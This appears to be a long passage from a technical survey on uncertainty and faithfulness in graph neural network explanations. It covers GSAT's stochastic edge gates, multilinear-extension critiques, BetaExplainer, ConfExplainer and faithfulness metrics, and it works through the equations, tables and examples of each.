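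Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, reverse the usual order and use uncertainty to set the attention. They measure each node's uncertainty in two ways. One is the variance of a GCN's predictions under Monte Carlo dropout. The other is a prediction of how many different labels occur nearby, since attackers often connect nodes with different labels. Each node u, with uncertainty Uᵤ, then gets a value

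Att(u) = exp( −ζ Uᵤ )

where ζ controls how strongly uncertainty counts, and each edge takes the smaller value of its two ends. If one end has 0.90 and the other 0.14, the edge has a weight of 0.14. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, this protected accuracy against three kinds of attack better than an earlier defence did.

A formula sets these weights, so their meaning is clear. A low weight means that the model is uncertain about one of the edge's two nodes, not that the edge had little effect. Feng and colleagues also found that predicted labels were less accurate for nodes with higher uncertainty. This supports the defence but does not test an explanation.

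### A distribution for each edge's importance

Explanations of the same model can vary between runs of the explainer. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) ran GNNExplainer five times on the same predictions, changing only its random starting point, and compared the six top-ranked edges from each run. The average distance between these sets was 4.39, where 0 means they are identical.

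*BetaExplainer* (Sloneker, Patel and colleagues, 2024) is a post-hoc explainer that represents uncertainty about edge importance by fitting a Beta distribution to a mask value between 0 and 1 for each edge. At each step, it draws a value for every edge, runs the trained GNN on the masked graph and adjusts the distributions to bring the output closer to the original output. Like GNNExplainer, it looks for edges that are sufficient for the prediction.

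A Beta distribution has two parameters and can take very different shapes with the same mean. Beta(50, 50) gives 0.5 ± 0.05, so the edge is worth keeping at about half strength. Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5 ± 0.35, with most of the probability near 0 and 1, so the edge is probably either needed or useless, but the method has not determined which. A single importance score of 0.5 does not distinguish these two cases.

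BetaExplainer fits an independent distribution to each edge, which is a problem when evidence is redundant. If a model needs only one of two nitro groups, a good mask keeps at least one. Independent distributions that keep each group half the time would drop both in a quarter of draws. To avoid this, the method has to keep both groups most of the time or consistently keep the same one, and the reader cannot tell from either result that the groups are interchangeable.

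The tests used seven simulated datasets. Five are large graphs containing house-shaped motifs, where a node's class depends on whether it has one or two motifs nearby. The other two simulate the activity of 100 genes in two types of cell, with 25% or 50% of the values removed. On all five motif datasets, BetaExplainer had significantly better unfaithfulness scores than GNNExplainer. On four of them, it also beat SubgraphX, which searches for an important subgraph. Sloneker and colleagues point out that their method minimises the same divergence that the unfaithfulness score measures, which probably helps it. On the gene datasets, it recovered the true connections significantly better than both other methods by F1 score. It was slower than GNNExplainer, taking 11.2 seconds instead of 2.1 on the basic motif dataset.

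They chose the starting parameters for each dataset by looking for balanced results across the measures. Some of these measures require the correct explanation, which someone with real data would not have. For the motif datasets, they also focused on the subgraph with the best results, so typical performance may be lower.

Sloneker and colleagues present the method as a way to quantify uncertainty, but their evidence concerns the importance scores. True edges scored higher on average than false ones, as they should with any good explainer. Sloneker and colleagues did not test whether edges with wide distributions were more likely to be misjudged than those with narrow ones.

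### An explainer that rates itself

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Explanation Reliable*, add a second network to a post-hoc explainer. The first network selects edges, much as PGExplainer does. The second takes the selection and the GNN's internal vectors and gives each edge a confidence C between 0 and 1. To train the combined system, ConfExplainer, they blend the explanation with noise:

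blended graph = C × explanation + (1 − C) × random noise

If the confidence C is 1, the explanation passes through unchanged, and if C is 0, noise replaces it. The blended graph is still used to predict the label, so low confidence in a useful edge makes the prediction worse. A separate loss trains the confidence directly, and the two networks take turns updating to avoid a trivial solution.

ConfExplainer recovered the known explanations more accurately than the other methods on four of five datasets. The figures below are AUROCs for explanations of a three-layer GCN, except in the last row, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE). The ensemble method averages explanations from models with different initializations.

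| | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-Carbonyl | Alkane-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.882 | 0.653 | 0.776 | 0.548 | 0.731 |
| Ensemble | 0.805 | 0.688 | 0.786 | 0.526 | 0.744 |
| ConfExplainer | 0.972 | 0.901 | 0.778 | 0.593 | 0.815 |
| ConfExplainer, ECE | 0.786 | 0.955 | 0.797 | 0.032 | 0.009 |

Averaging over an ensemble did slightly better than PGExplainer in three cases and worse in two. Training the confidence directly did not always help either. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, removing the confidence part of the loss raised ConfExplainer's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70.

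ConfExplainer ranks edges well on MUTAG but has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.955, close to the worst possible, while on Fluoride-Carbonyl it ranks edges poorly but has a tiny ECE. This is probably because few edges in a molecule belong to the correct explanation. If 4% do, a method that scores every edge near 0 has an ECE of about 0.04, although its scores are uninformative, and one that scores every edge near 1 has an ECE of about 0.96, even if the correct edges score slightly higher and rank first. The other explainers in the comparison have no separate confidence score, so the reported ECE probably uses the edges' importance scores and does not test C.

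Zhang and colleagues reply that ECE measures uncertainty, which they consider different from confidence. This defence is weak, because a confidence score is useful only if explanations with high scores are right more often. Their better evidence is that adding noise to the input lowered the confidence. In one BA-2motifs graph, confidence fell from 0.86 to 0.53 and then to 0.04 as the noise increased. But the explanation's accuracy collapsed only at the last step, so the first drop in confidence was a response to noise rather than to a mistake. They also show a correct explanation with a confidence of 0.86 and a failed one with 0.29, but these come from different datasets. A more convincing test would check whether, among many explanations from the same dataset without added noise, the less confident ones are worse.

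### Does the uncertainty predict mistakes?

An error bar normally says how far an estimate may be from a true value. An attention weight has no such value to miss, because the network computes it exactly and then uses it. The idea of an error makes sense only once the weight stands for something else, such as the effect of removing the edge. One could then check whether the effect falls inside a 90% interval about 90% of the time. The methods above were tested in other ways:

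| Method | What varies | What sets the spread | Evidence about the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | attention scores | learned for each input | calibration of predictions, one patient |
| Fan and colleagues | attention weights | one setting per dataset | mistakes in predictions |
| Dropout, as in Feng and colleagues | model parameters | dropout rate | mistakes in predictions |
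| Sloneker and colleagues | edge mask | fitted for each edge | none for the spread |
| Zhang and colleagues | nothing, a network rates each edge | no spread | added noise, selected examples |

Well-calibrated predictions do not guarantee well-calibrated explanations. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), nodes that the model classified with 90 to 100% confidence tended to have less accurate explanations than other nodes. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025) describes a graph model designed to give both calibrated predictions and explanatory subgraphs, but tests calibration only for the predictions.

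*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), which is not about graphs, proves a limit on how far an explanation made by changing the input can be from the ideal one. The limit depends on how badly calibrated the model is on the changed inputs. A model that is overconfident about graphs with missing edges could therefore give misleading edge-removal scores. This is a worst-case limit, so it does not identify which explanations are wrong.

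*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct check. It feeds the weighted graph from which a self-explainable GNN predicts back into the same model and measures how much each edge's score changes. On BA-2motifs, the edges with large changes were mostly outside the known explanation, while scores for the correct edges stayed fairly stable. This held for four kinds of model, including one based on GAT. A large change on the second pass was therefore a sign that a high score might be a mistake.

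They explain the pattern by supposing that the model recognises some edges from the features of their own nodes, while the scores of others depend on the surrounding edges. Feeding back the weighted graph changes the surroundings, so only the second group should shift. They use this to correct the scores:

new score = score × (1 − η × change)

with negative results set to 0. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.8 and changes by 0.5, while a correct edge scores 0.7 and changes by 0.05. With η = 1, the new scores are 0.40 and 0.67, which puts the correct edge first. The correction consistently improved agreement with the known explanations and added only about 4 to 6% to the computing time. Combining it with an ensemble, the remedy that Tai and colleagues had proposed in their earlier study of redundancy, helped further, which suggests that the two methods catch different mistakes.

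Because the known explanations are planted, the check mainly measures plausibility. The warning sign also becomes less reliable if training penalises long explanations too heavily. Under the strongest penalty, the scores of correct edges began to depend on their surroundings too, and the model's accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may recognise some irrelevant edges as confidently as the correct ones. Such an edge scores high on both passes, so the correction leaves it in place.

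## GSAT: randomness as the explanation, and the objection to it

Most of the methods above report an edge's importance and its uncertainty separately. Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), a self-explainable GNN for classifying whole graphs, uses one number for both. Despite the name, its attention is an edge gate. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, designed GSAT to drop edges at random during training and to learn which edges to keep every time, and those edges are the explanation.

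### A keep-probability for every edge

GSAT runs its GNN twice on each graph. The first run computes a vector for every node from the whole graph. A small network then takes the vectors at the two ends of each edge and outputs p, the probability of keeping that edge. GSAT randomly sets a gate for each edge to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, then multiplies the edge's messages by it. The second run predicts the label from the thinned graph, using the same GNN except for its last layers. After training, GSAT ranks the edges by p, and the edges with p near 1 form the explanation.

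Gradient descent cannot adjust p through a hard choice between 0 and 1. GSAT therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which draws a number between 0 and 1 that exceeds one half with probability p.

For molecules and images, Miao and colleagues found it more useful to learn a probability for each node and to multiply the gates of the two nodes that an edge connects. If both nodes have a probability of 0.7, the edge between them is kept with probability 0.49. Edges that share a node therefore tend to be kept or dropped together.

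### The information bottleneck

If training rewarded only correct predictions, the model could simply keep every edge. GSAT's training therefore includes a penalty based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a model should retain as little information about its input as it can while still predicting the label. Write G for the graph, G_S for the thinned graph and Y for the label. The aim is to maximise

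I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G)

where I is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from knowing the other, and β sets the cost of retaining information.

An earlier model, IB-subgraph, applied this principle without randomness. If the selected subgraph depends only on G, its mutual information with G equals its own entropy, and the easiest way to lower that is to select small subgraphs. Randomly dropping edges also lowers the mutual information, because knowing G is not enough to tell which edges survived. GSAT therefore doesn't have to limit the explanation's size or require its parts to connect. This helps with handwritten digits, whose strokes vary in length, and with graphs that contain several separate motifs.

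Neither information term is practical to compute exactly, so GSAT replaces both with bounds. The loss for one graph is

−log P(Y | G_S) + β Σₑ [ pₑ log(pₑ / r) + (1 − pₑ) log((1 − pₑ) / (1 − r)) ]

The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each edge's gate and a default gate that is open with probability r. Miao and colleagues start training with r at 0.9 and lower it in steps to 0.7 for most datasets and to 0.5 for BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. β is 1 divided by the number of edges, so the penalty is an average over edges.

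With r = 0.7, the penalty for one edge, in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and the standard deviation of its gate are:

| Keep-probability p | Penalty | Standard deviation of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |

An edge that makes no difference to the prediction stays at 0.7, where it adds no penalty. Suppose the label depends on a cycle of five edges in a graph of 25 edges. At p = 0.7, the whole cycle survives in only 0.7⁵ = 17% of draws. Raising all five probabilities to 1 adds 5 × 0.36 / 25 = 0.07 nats to the loss. Guessing between two equally likely classes gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so keeping the cycle is well worth the penalty.

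The penalty is only an upper limit on the information that the thinned graph retains. A model that deleted every edge would retain no information about edges, yet it would receive the highest penalty, 1.20 per edge. The default r is therefore a practical choice, not one determined by the bottleneck principle. Miao and colleagues usually got their best results with r between 0.5 and 0.9. Values near 0 often made the explanations worse or more variable.

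### One number for importance and uncertainty

Like the 0-or-1 attention that Heo and colleagues replaced, a GSAT gate has a variance of p(1 − p), so p determines the variance. As p rises from 0.7 to 1, an edge becomes both more important and less random. GSAT cannot represent an edge that is probably important but might not be. BetaExplainer can assign an edge 0.7 ± 0.05 or 0.7 ± 0.3, but a GSAT gate at 0.7 always has a standard deviation of 0.46.

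As in VGAT, the randomness is noise the model adds to itself, so it does not measure doubt about whether an edge matters. An edge's probability settles near 0.7 when the evidence clearly shows that the edge is irrelevant, and it may also stay near 0.7 when the evidence is mixed.

A value of 0.7 also looks high to anyone who expects irrelevant edges to be near 0. Miao and colleagues rescale the probabilities in their figures so that the lowest in each graph becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This makes the ranking visible but hides the size of the differences. A graph whose probabilities run from 0.70 to 0.72 would show as much contrast as one whose probabilities run from 0 to 1.

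### Agreement with known answers

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT on datasets where the relevant edges are known. In MNIST-75sp, the graphs of image patches that Knyazev and colleagues had used, the relevant patches are those that contain part of the digit. Spurious-Motif has three classes, each with its own motif, which is attached to a base graph that is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. In training, each motif appears with one particular base with probability b, so the base is a misleading clue to the label. The pairing is random in testing.

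All the methods used GIN, a GNN that sums the messages each node receives. DIR, another self-explainable model, trains on recombined subgraphs to find patterns that stay predictive when their surroundings change. The table gives AUROCs measured against the known answers, averaged over ten random seeds for every method except IB-subgraph, which had five.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 |
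|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.589 |
| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.723 |
| GraphMask | 0.925 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| IB-subgraph | 0.861 | 0.910 | 0.512 | 0.573 | 0.473 |
| DIR | 0.828 | 0.644 | 0.324 | 0.782 | 0.491 |
| GSAT | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.720 |
| GSAT, starting from a trained GIN | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.836 |

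GSAT's scores also varied much less between seeds. On MUTAG, their standard deviation was 0.005, compared with 0.171 for PGExplainer. GSAT was also faster, taking about 15 minutes for 100 passes through a dataset of molecules that may inhibit HIV, compared with about 150 hours for IB-subgraph.

These scores measure plausibility, so a post-hoc explainer scores lower if it faithfully describes a GIN that does not use the accepted chemical groups. GSAT trains its own predictor together with its gates, so a higher AUROC does not show whether the predictor has learned to use the right chemical groups, the gates more accurately identify what the predictor uses, or both.

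On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask found the accepted groups within the first five to ten passes through the data, then lost them as their training loss kept falling. Miao and colleagues regard this as overfitting, but it could also mean that the explainers were getting closer to what the GIN used. The table gives the explainers' scores at the end of training, after this decline. However, GSAT also beats the higher scores that Luo and colleagues originally published for PGExplainer, 0.926 on BA-2Motifs and 0.873 on MUTAG.

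The Spurious-Motif results show that GSAT can produce plausible gates without predicting well. With b = 0.9, GSAT started from a trained GIN ranked the motif's edges well, with an AUROC of 0.836, but classified only 39.7% of the test graphs correctly. Guessing would give 33%, and an ordinary GIN got 38.6%. The motif alone determines the label, so a model that used it properly would have been right almost every time. GSAT's predictions must have depended heavily on something else, or on the motif in a way that did not distinguish the classes.

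GSAT trained from scratch had less accurate gates on this dataset (0.720) but better predictions (44.2%). With b = 0.5, it raised accuracy from 39.9% to 52.7%. The benefit depends on the underlying network. With PNA, a GNN that combines several summaries of the messages, such as their mean and maximum, GSAT lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 57.0% at b = 0.9.

### How much the randomness contributes

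To test the design, Miao and colleagues removed the random draws, the penalty, or both. Without random draws, each message is simply multiplied by p. The AUROCs on Spurious-Motif were:

| Version | GIN, b = 0.7 | GIN, b = 0.9 | PNA, b = 0.7 | PNA, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GSAT | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.869 | 0.887 |
| No penalty | 0.659 | 0.663 | 0.789 | 0.805 |
| No randomness | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.764 | 0.802 |
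| Neither | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

With GIN, removing only the randomness hurts most, even more than removing both the randomness and the penalty. This makes sense because the penalty limits information only if the gates are random. A fixed gate of 0.7 shrinks a message without removing any information, and a later layer can undo this by multiplying by 1/0.7. Without randomness, the penalty pulls the gates of useful and useless edges towards the same value for no benefit.

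Comparing the second and fourth rows isolates the effect of randomness better, because neither version has a penalty. There, randomness improves the AUROC by 0.053 in one case and makes almost no difference in the other three. Scores vary widely between seeds, so even that gain may be noise. GSAT's advantage therefore seems to come from combining random gates with the penalty, with little from random gates alone.

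Miao and colleagues suggest that the ablation is also evidence against ordinary attention, as in GAT, because ordinary attention is not random. This evidence is indirect because the version without randomness, unlike a GAT, uses one gate per edge for the whole network, has no softmax, and includes a penalty that impairs its performance.

### What the theorem guarantees

GSAT also comes with a theorem. Suppose that every graph contains a subgraph G* that determines its label through an invertible function, up to random noise that is independent of the graph. Then for any β from 0 to 1, selecting G* maximises the information bottleneck objective. The proof rewrites the objective as

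(1 − β) I(Y; G) − (1 − β) I(G; Y | G_S) − β I(G; G_S | Y)

The first term is the same for every selection. The second penalizes leaving out information about the label, and the third penalizes including information about the graph that the label does not already provide. Neither penalty can be negative, and according to the proof, both are zero for G*.

Much depends on the word "invertible", which means that each label goes with exactly one pattern, so either can be determined from the other. BA-2Motifs meets this condition because one class has a house and the other has a cycle. MUTAG does not, because either a nitro or an amino group can mark a molecule as mutagenic. Neither do the digit images, since people write a 7 in different ways.

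The theorem also allows levels of noise at which its proof fails. Suppose there are two equally common patterns, one for each class, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The pattern shares 0.53 bits of information with the label and 1 bit with the graph. At β = 1, selecting the pattern gives 0.53 − 1 = −0.47, which is worse than the 0 from selecting nothing. The proof is sound when the labels have no noise.

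Even then, the theorem proves that G* is a best selection, but not that it is the only one. A model could select one arbitrary edge whenever a graph contains a house, and nothing whenever it contains a cycle. The selection and the label would each determine the other, so this selection would tie with G* despite being useless as an explanation. Later experiments have shown that GSAT can return uninformative subgraphs.

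Miao and colleagues conclude from the theorem that GSAT can remove spurious correlations. For β below 1, a base graph that matches the label 90% of the time scores lower than the motif. But a base graph that always matches the label can tie with the motif, and no objective based only on the training data could distinguish them. The theorem also applies to the exact objective, while training minimises a bound that depends on r.

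### Averaging edges or averaging predictions

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, object to how GSAT and similar models turn edge probabilities into predictions. If p is the probability of keeping an edge, the probabilities describe many possible subgraphs, and the prediction should be the average of the predictions for all of them. But a model that multiplies each message by p makes a single prediction from an average graph.

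A model's output on the average graph can differ from its average output over sampled subgraphs. For example, a model might output (a + b)², where a and b are the gates of two independent edges with p = 0.5. In the average graph, both gates are 0.5, so the output is (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1. Sampling gives four equally likely subgraphs with outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 4, which average 1.5.

Squares like these appear even in a GNN without nonlinear functions, if it has at least two layers. Information can travel from one node to another and back, crossing the same edge twice. In a sampled subgraph, the edge is present both times or absent both times, so this route is open with probability p. In the average graph, the route has a strength of p × p. For p = 0.7, that is 0.49 instead of 0.7.

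Chen and colleagues prove that the two calculations cannot agree in a linear GNN with more than one layer. Their proof is too broad as printed because it raises each entry of the connection matrix, rather than the matrix itself, to a power, which treats every route as if it crossed one edge repeatedly. The average graph gives the right answer for a route that uses each edge only once. The conclusion still holds in general for graphs with two-way edges, where routes can double back.

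They call the average over subgraphs the subgraph multilinear extension. For a classifier f and probabilities p, it is

F(p; G) = Σ_S f(S) × Π_{e in S} pₑ × Π_{e not in S} (1 − pₑ)

where the sum runs over all subgraphs S. Each term is the prediction for one subgraph multiplied by the chance of drawing it. The name refers to the fact that F changes along a straight line when one probability changes and the others stay fixed. In the example, F = pₐ + p_b + 2pₐp_b, which is 1.5 when both probabilities are 0.5. The sum is too long to compute directly for most graphs. One with 25 edges already has more than 33 million subgraphs.

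If all the probabilities were 0 or 1, the average graph would be an actual subgraph and the problem would disappear. But GSAT's penalty keeps the probabilities of irrelevant edges near r.

The objection is strongest against interpreting p as a probability after training. It does not by itself show that the gates are unfaithful, since a model could use each edge at partial strength and have gates that correctly describe those strengths. It also simplifies GSAT's training, which draws new random gates at every step, but those draws are still numbers between 0 and 1, so the classifier rarely receives a true subgraph.

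Chen and colleagues note that the published GSAT software also departs from the method's formula by computing the penalty from unnormalised gate scores instead of from p. GSAT's developers acknowledged this and said it worked better in practice. Chen and colleagues used the formula as written in their own experiments and found that the two versions performed about equally well.

### Replacing the gates at random

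Chen and colleagues proposed a measure called counterfactual fidelity to check whether the gates matter to predictions. Formally, a model has counterfactual fidelity ε if its predictions for any two graphs differ by at least ε × δ whenever the graphs' true label probabilities differ by at least δ.

Checking every pair of graphs is impossible, so the practical test replaces a trained model's gate scores with random ones that have the same mean and spread, recomputes the prediction, and measures how much the class probabilities change. It averages this change over many random replacements and many graphs. If the predictions hardly change, they do not depend much on the gates. Jain and Wallace used the same reasoning when they shuffled attention weights in text models, and Chen and colleagues cite their work as an inspiration.

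On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a model that averages predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. Under other measures of distance between predictions, the difference was as much as tenfold. Unlike agreement with a planted motif, this is direct evidence about the model, and it suggests that GSAT's classifier uses its gates only partly.

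A high score is less informative than a low one. The test randomises all the gates together, so it cannot show whether the edges with the largest gates matter more than the others. A model that depended entirely on one irrelevant edge could score well. The score also depends on the model's confidence. If new gates reverse a prediction from 99% to 1%, the probabilities move by 0.98, but a reversal from 60% to 40% moves them by only 0.2.

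Chen and colleagues support the measure with a proof that a model close to the multilinear extension must have high counterfactual fidelity. But they define "close" by comparing the model's predictions with the true label probabilities, so the proof would apply to any accurate classifier, including one with no gates. For instance, if a model's predictions are within 0.05 of the true label probabilities, and those probabilities differ by 0.5 between two graphs, its predictions for the two graphs must differ by at least 0.4.

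### Two remedies

Their own model, the Graph Multilinear Network (GMT), comes in two forms. GMT-lin multiplies messages by the gates in only one layer, so no route can pass through the same gate twice. Applying the gates in the first layer worked best. The other layers use the original graph, so an edge with a gate of zero still carries messages in every later layer. The explanation is weaker than GSAT's in this respect, because in GSAT such an edge carries no messages in the predicting run.

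GMT-sam draws many subgraphs from the probabilities, makes a prediction from each and averages the results. Each draw uses gates of exactly 0 or 1, and training uses an approximate gradient. More draws bring the average closer to the multilinear extension. With 100 draws, the random error in a predicted probability has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. On BA-2Motifs, 100 draws increased the time for one training pass through the data from 0.7 to 6.3 seconds.

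Drawing more subgraphs can also make training fail. If every p equals r, the penalty is zero, and the model may converge to this state, in which the gates do not distinguish any edges. Chen and colleagues found this more likely with repeated sampling. On BA-2Motifs and MNIST-75sp, they avoided it by starting with r = 1 and drawing only one subgraph at first.

They retrained GSAT for comparison. The last row repeats the scores that Miao and colleagues published for GSAT starting from a trained GIN.

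| AUROC, with GIN | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, retrained | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.805 | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.653 |
| GMT-lin | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.830 | 0.761 | 0.765 | 0.806 |
| GMT-sam | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.735 |
| GSAT, starting from a trained GIN | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.836 |

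GMT-sam clearly improves on GSAT trained from scratch, especially on Spurious-Motif. But when GSAT starts from a trained GIN, it does about as well on Spurious-Motif without averaging over subgraphs, and better at b = 0.9. The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little. Still, a better starting point seems to help as much as a better approximation of the multilinear extension. GMT also had more settings to tune, including the penalty weight, the number of draws and r, while GSAT used its recommended settings.

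The approximation argument also predicts that GMT-sam will beat GMT-lin, since GMT-sam applies to nonlinear networks too. But GMT-lin had the higher AUROC on three of four datasets of points in space, from particle physics and biochemistry. On one of those three, which involves molecules with known functional groups, GMT-lin reached 0.962, compared with 0.939 for GMT-sam and 0.892 for LRI, a model similar to GSAT.

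Chen and colleagues tested GMT on node classification without relying on known answers, using graphs ranging from Cora to a network of 34,493 physicists. They report that GMT improved both sufficiency and counterfactual fidelity while predicting about as well as other self-explainable models, although GMT-lin sometimes did worse than GSAT.

### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

In the final form of GMT-sam, Chen and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by freezing the part that computes the gates and training a new classifier. Instead of averaging over subgraphs, this classifier multiplies messages by the gates as GSAT does, which is the calculation they criticised. They tried several ways of using the frozen gates, including setting the lowest ones to zero.

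| Accuracy on Spurious-Motif, with GIN | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| GMT-sam, original classifier | 46.9% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| GMT-sam, new classifier, gates unchanged | 47.7% | 44.1% | 40.7% |
| GMT-sam, new classifier, lowest gates set to zero | 60.1% | 54.3% | 55.8% |

Averaging over subgraphs improved accuracy little or not at all over GSAT, except at b = 0.7. The new classifier also didn't help when the gates were unchanged. Nearly all of the gain appeared when the edges with the lowest gates were removed from the new classifier's input.

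This is good evidence for the gates. The remaining edges hold enough information for better predictions than the full set of weighted edges, so the discarded edges evidently contained misleading information. However, the retrained classifier may use the remaining edges differently from the original one, as in *GInX-Eval*. Setting GSAT's lowest gates to zero in the same way would show whether the gain depends on GMT's training. Retraining the classifier on GSAT's frozen gates left its accuracy between 45% and 48%, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of removing edges.

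Averaging over subgraphs also does not determine which clues a model learns. If the base graph predicts the label in training, a model can average its predictions perfectly and still rely on the base. In *MetaGMT*, Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of GMT, arguing that its explanations can still reflect spurious correlations. They propose a meta-learning method with two nested levels of optimisation to make the explanations more faithful.

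## Explanations unrelated to the decision, and tests that miss them

A gate that follows a spurious clue at least shows what the model used. But a self-explainable GNN can also highlight nodes that did not affect its decision, and such explanations pass several common faithfulness tests.

### What each score changes

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that faithfulness scores differ in how they measure a change in the output and, more importantly, in which changes to the graph they allow. They proposed the last score listed for each property in this table.

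| Score | Property | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | sufficiency | sets all features outside the explanation to zero |
| Fid₋ | sufficiency | removes everything outside the explanation |
| RFid₋ | sufficiency | deletes random edges outside the explanation |
| PS | sufficiency | multiplies everything outside by its relevance score |
| Suf | sufficiency | replaces everything outside with part of another graph |
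| Fid₊ | necessity | removes the whole explanation |
| RFid₊ | necessity | deletes random edges of the explanation |
| PN | necessity | multiplies the explanation by its relevance scores |
| Nec | necessity | deletes a fixed number of the explanation's edges |

They proved that, for a suitable model and graph, the choice of allowed changes can move the same explanation from one end of the scale to the other.

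Suppose a model predicts class A unless the graph contains a square of four nodes, and the explanation for a class A graph is one arbitrary edge. Removing everything else leaves a graph without a square, so the prediction holds and Fid₋ is perfect. The prediction reverses if everything else is replaced with most of a graph that contains a square, so Suf is poor. Suf is the better measure here because the model relied on the absence of a square, and the highlighted edge is irrelevant to that.

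The choice of changes can also affect which model scores best. Azzolin and colleagues compared GSAT with LECI and CIGA, two models designed to handle shifts in the data, on an artificial dataset called Motif2. When the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs, sufficiency was 81 for LECI, 78 for GSAT and 65 for CIGA, on a scale where 100 is best. With only edge deletions, GSAT scored 84, LECI 82 and CIGA 73. The gap between the top two is within the variation between seeds, so their reversal is weak evidence. CIGA's results are stronger evidence, because its score with swaps was 85, the highest of the three, on graphs from a shifted distribution. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless the study states which changes it made and where the replacement graphs came from. Otherwise, a bank that has to certify its explanations could choose the settings that give them the best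 scores.

Most necessity scores do not penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer GNN runs on a chain of nodes, each sending a message to the next. Only the last node's direct neighbour can affect its prediction, so the ideal explanation is the single edge between them. Fid₊ gives the same score to an explanation containing the entire chain, because deleting either explanation cuts the last node off. RFid₊ also fails to penalise the extra edges. It deletes each highlighted edge with the same probability, so adding useless edges does not change the chance of deleting the important one.

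Nec avoids this by deleting a fixed number of edges. If it deletes one, the chance of removing the important edge is one half in a two-edge explanation and one tenth in a ten-edge explanation. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Nec fell from 54 to 34, while RFid₊ rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The number of deletions has to be the same across the dataset. If it were 10% of each graph's edges, a two-edge explanation would lose one edge in a 10-edge graph and both in a 20-edge graph, so the score would partly depend on graph size.

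They also proved that perfect faithfulness is useless for an ordinary GNN that gives a different output for every input. Everything within such a network's reach affects the output at least slightly, so a perfectly faithful explanation would have to include all of it. This result doesn't apply to self-explainable models because they have a separate selection step, but that step creates another problem.

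### The best possible model can give an irrelevant explanation

In GSAT and similar models, a selector reads the whole graph and sets the gates, and a classifier predicts from the gated graph. If the selector infers the label, it can encode that label in its choice of nodes, so the chosen nodes may not be the evidence for the label.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, built a dataset to make this visible. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes with random connections, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph contains both the green and the violet node, so neither carries any information about the label. Yet the following model is always right:

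- The selector counts the red and blue nodes. It highlights the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier predicts positive if it receives the violet node and negative if it receives the green one.

The explanation for every prediction is a green or violet node, although the model decided by counting red and blue.

They prove that such a model can be optimal. Suppose that the graph fully determines the label and that every graph contains the same set of nodes, one for each class. Suppose also that each gate must be either fully open or at the model's default for irrelevant nodes, with at least one fully open. Then a model that highlights the node assigned to the correct class, and predicts the label from it, has the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers GSAT, GMT-lin and LRI, as well as CAL, which tries to separate causal from incidental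 parts of a graph, and SMGNN, which penalises the size of the explanation.

GSAT's predictions are always right here, so its classification loss is zero and only the penalty for moving gates away from their default r remains. With r = 0.7, fully opening one gate adds 0.36 nats to the penalty before weighting, while opening the gates of 100 red and blue nodes would add about 36. At least one gate has to be open, so no selection has a lower penalty than a single node.

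Swapping the roles of green and violet gives another model with the same predictions and the same loss. Two training runs could therefore explain the same prediction with different nodes, and neither explanation would be better.

Azzolin and colleagues extended the result from single nodes to subgraphs that appear in only some of the graphs. If the selector can find an uninformative subgraph, no larger than the true explanation, to stand for each label, the loss is no higher when it highlights these subgraphs than when it highlights the true explanation. A penalty on size can therefore favour a small irrelevant fragment over a larger motif that determines the label.

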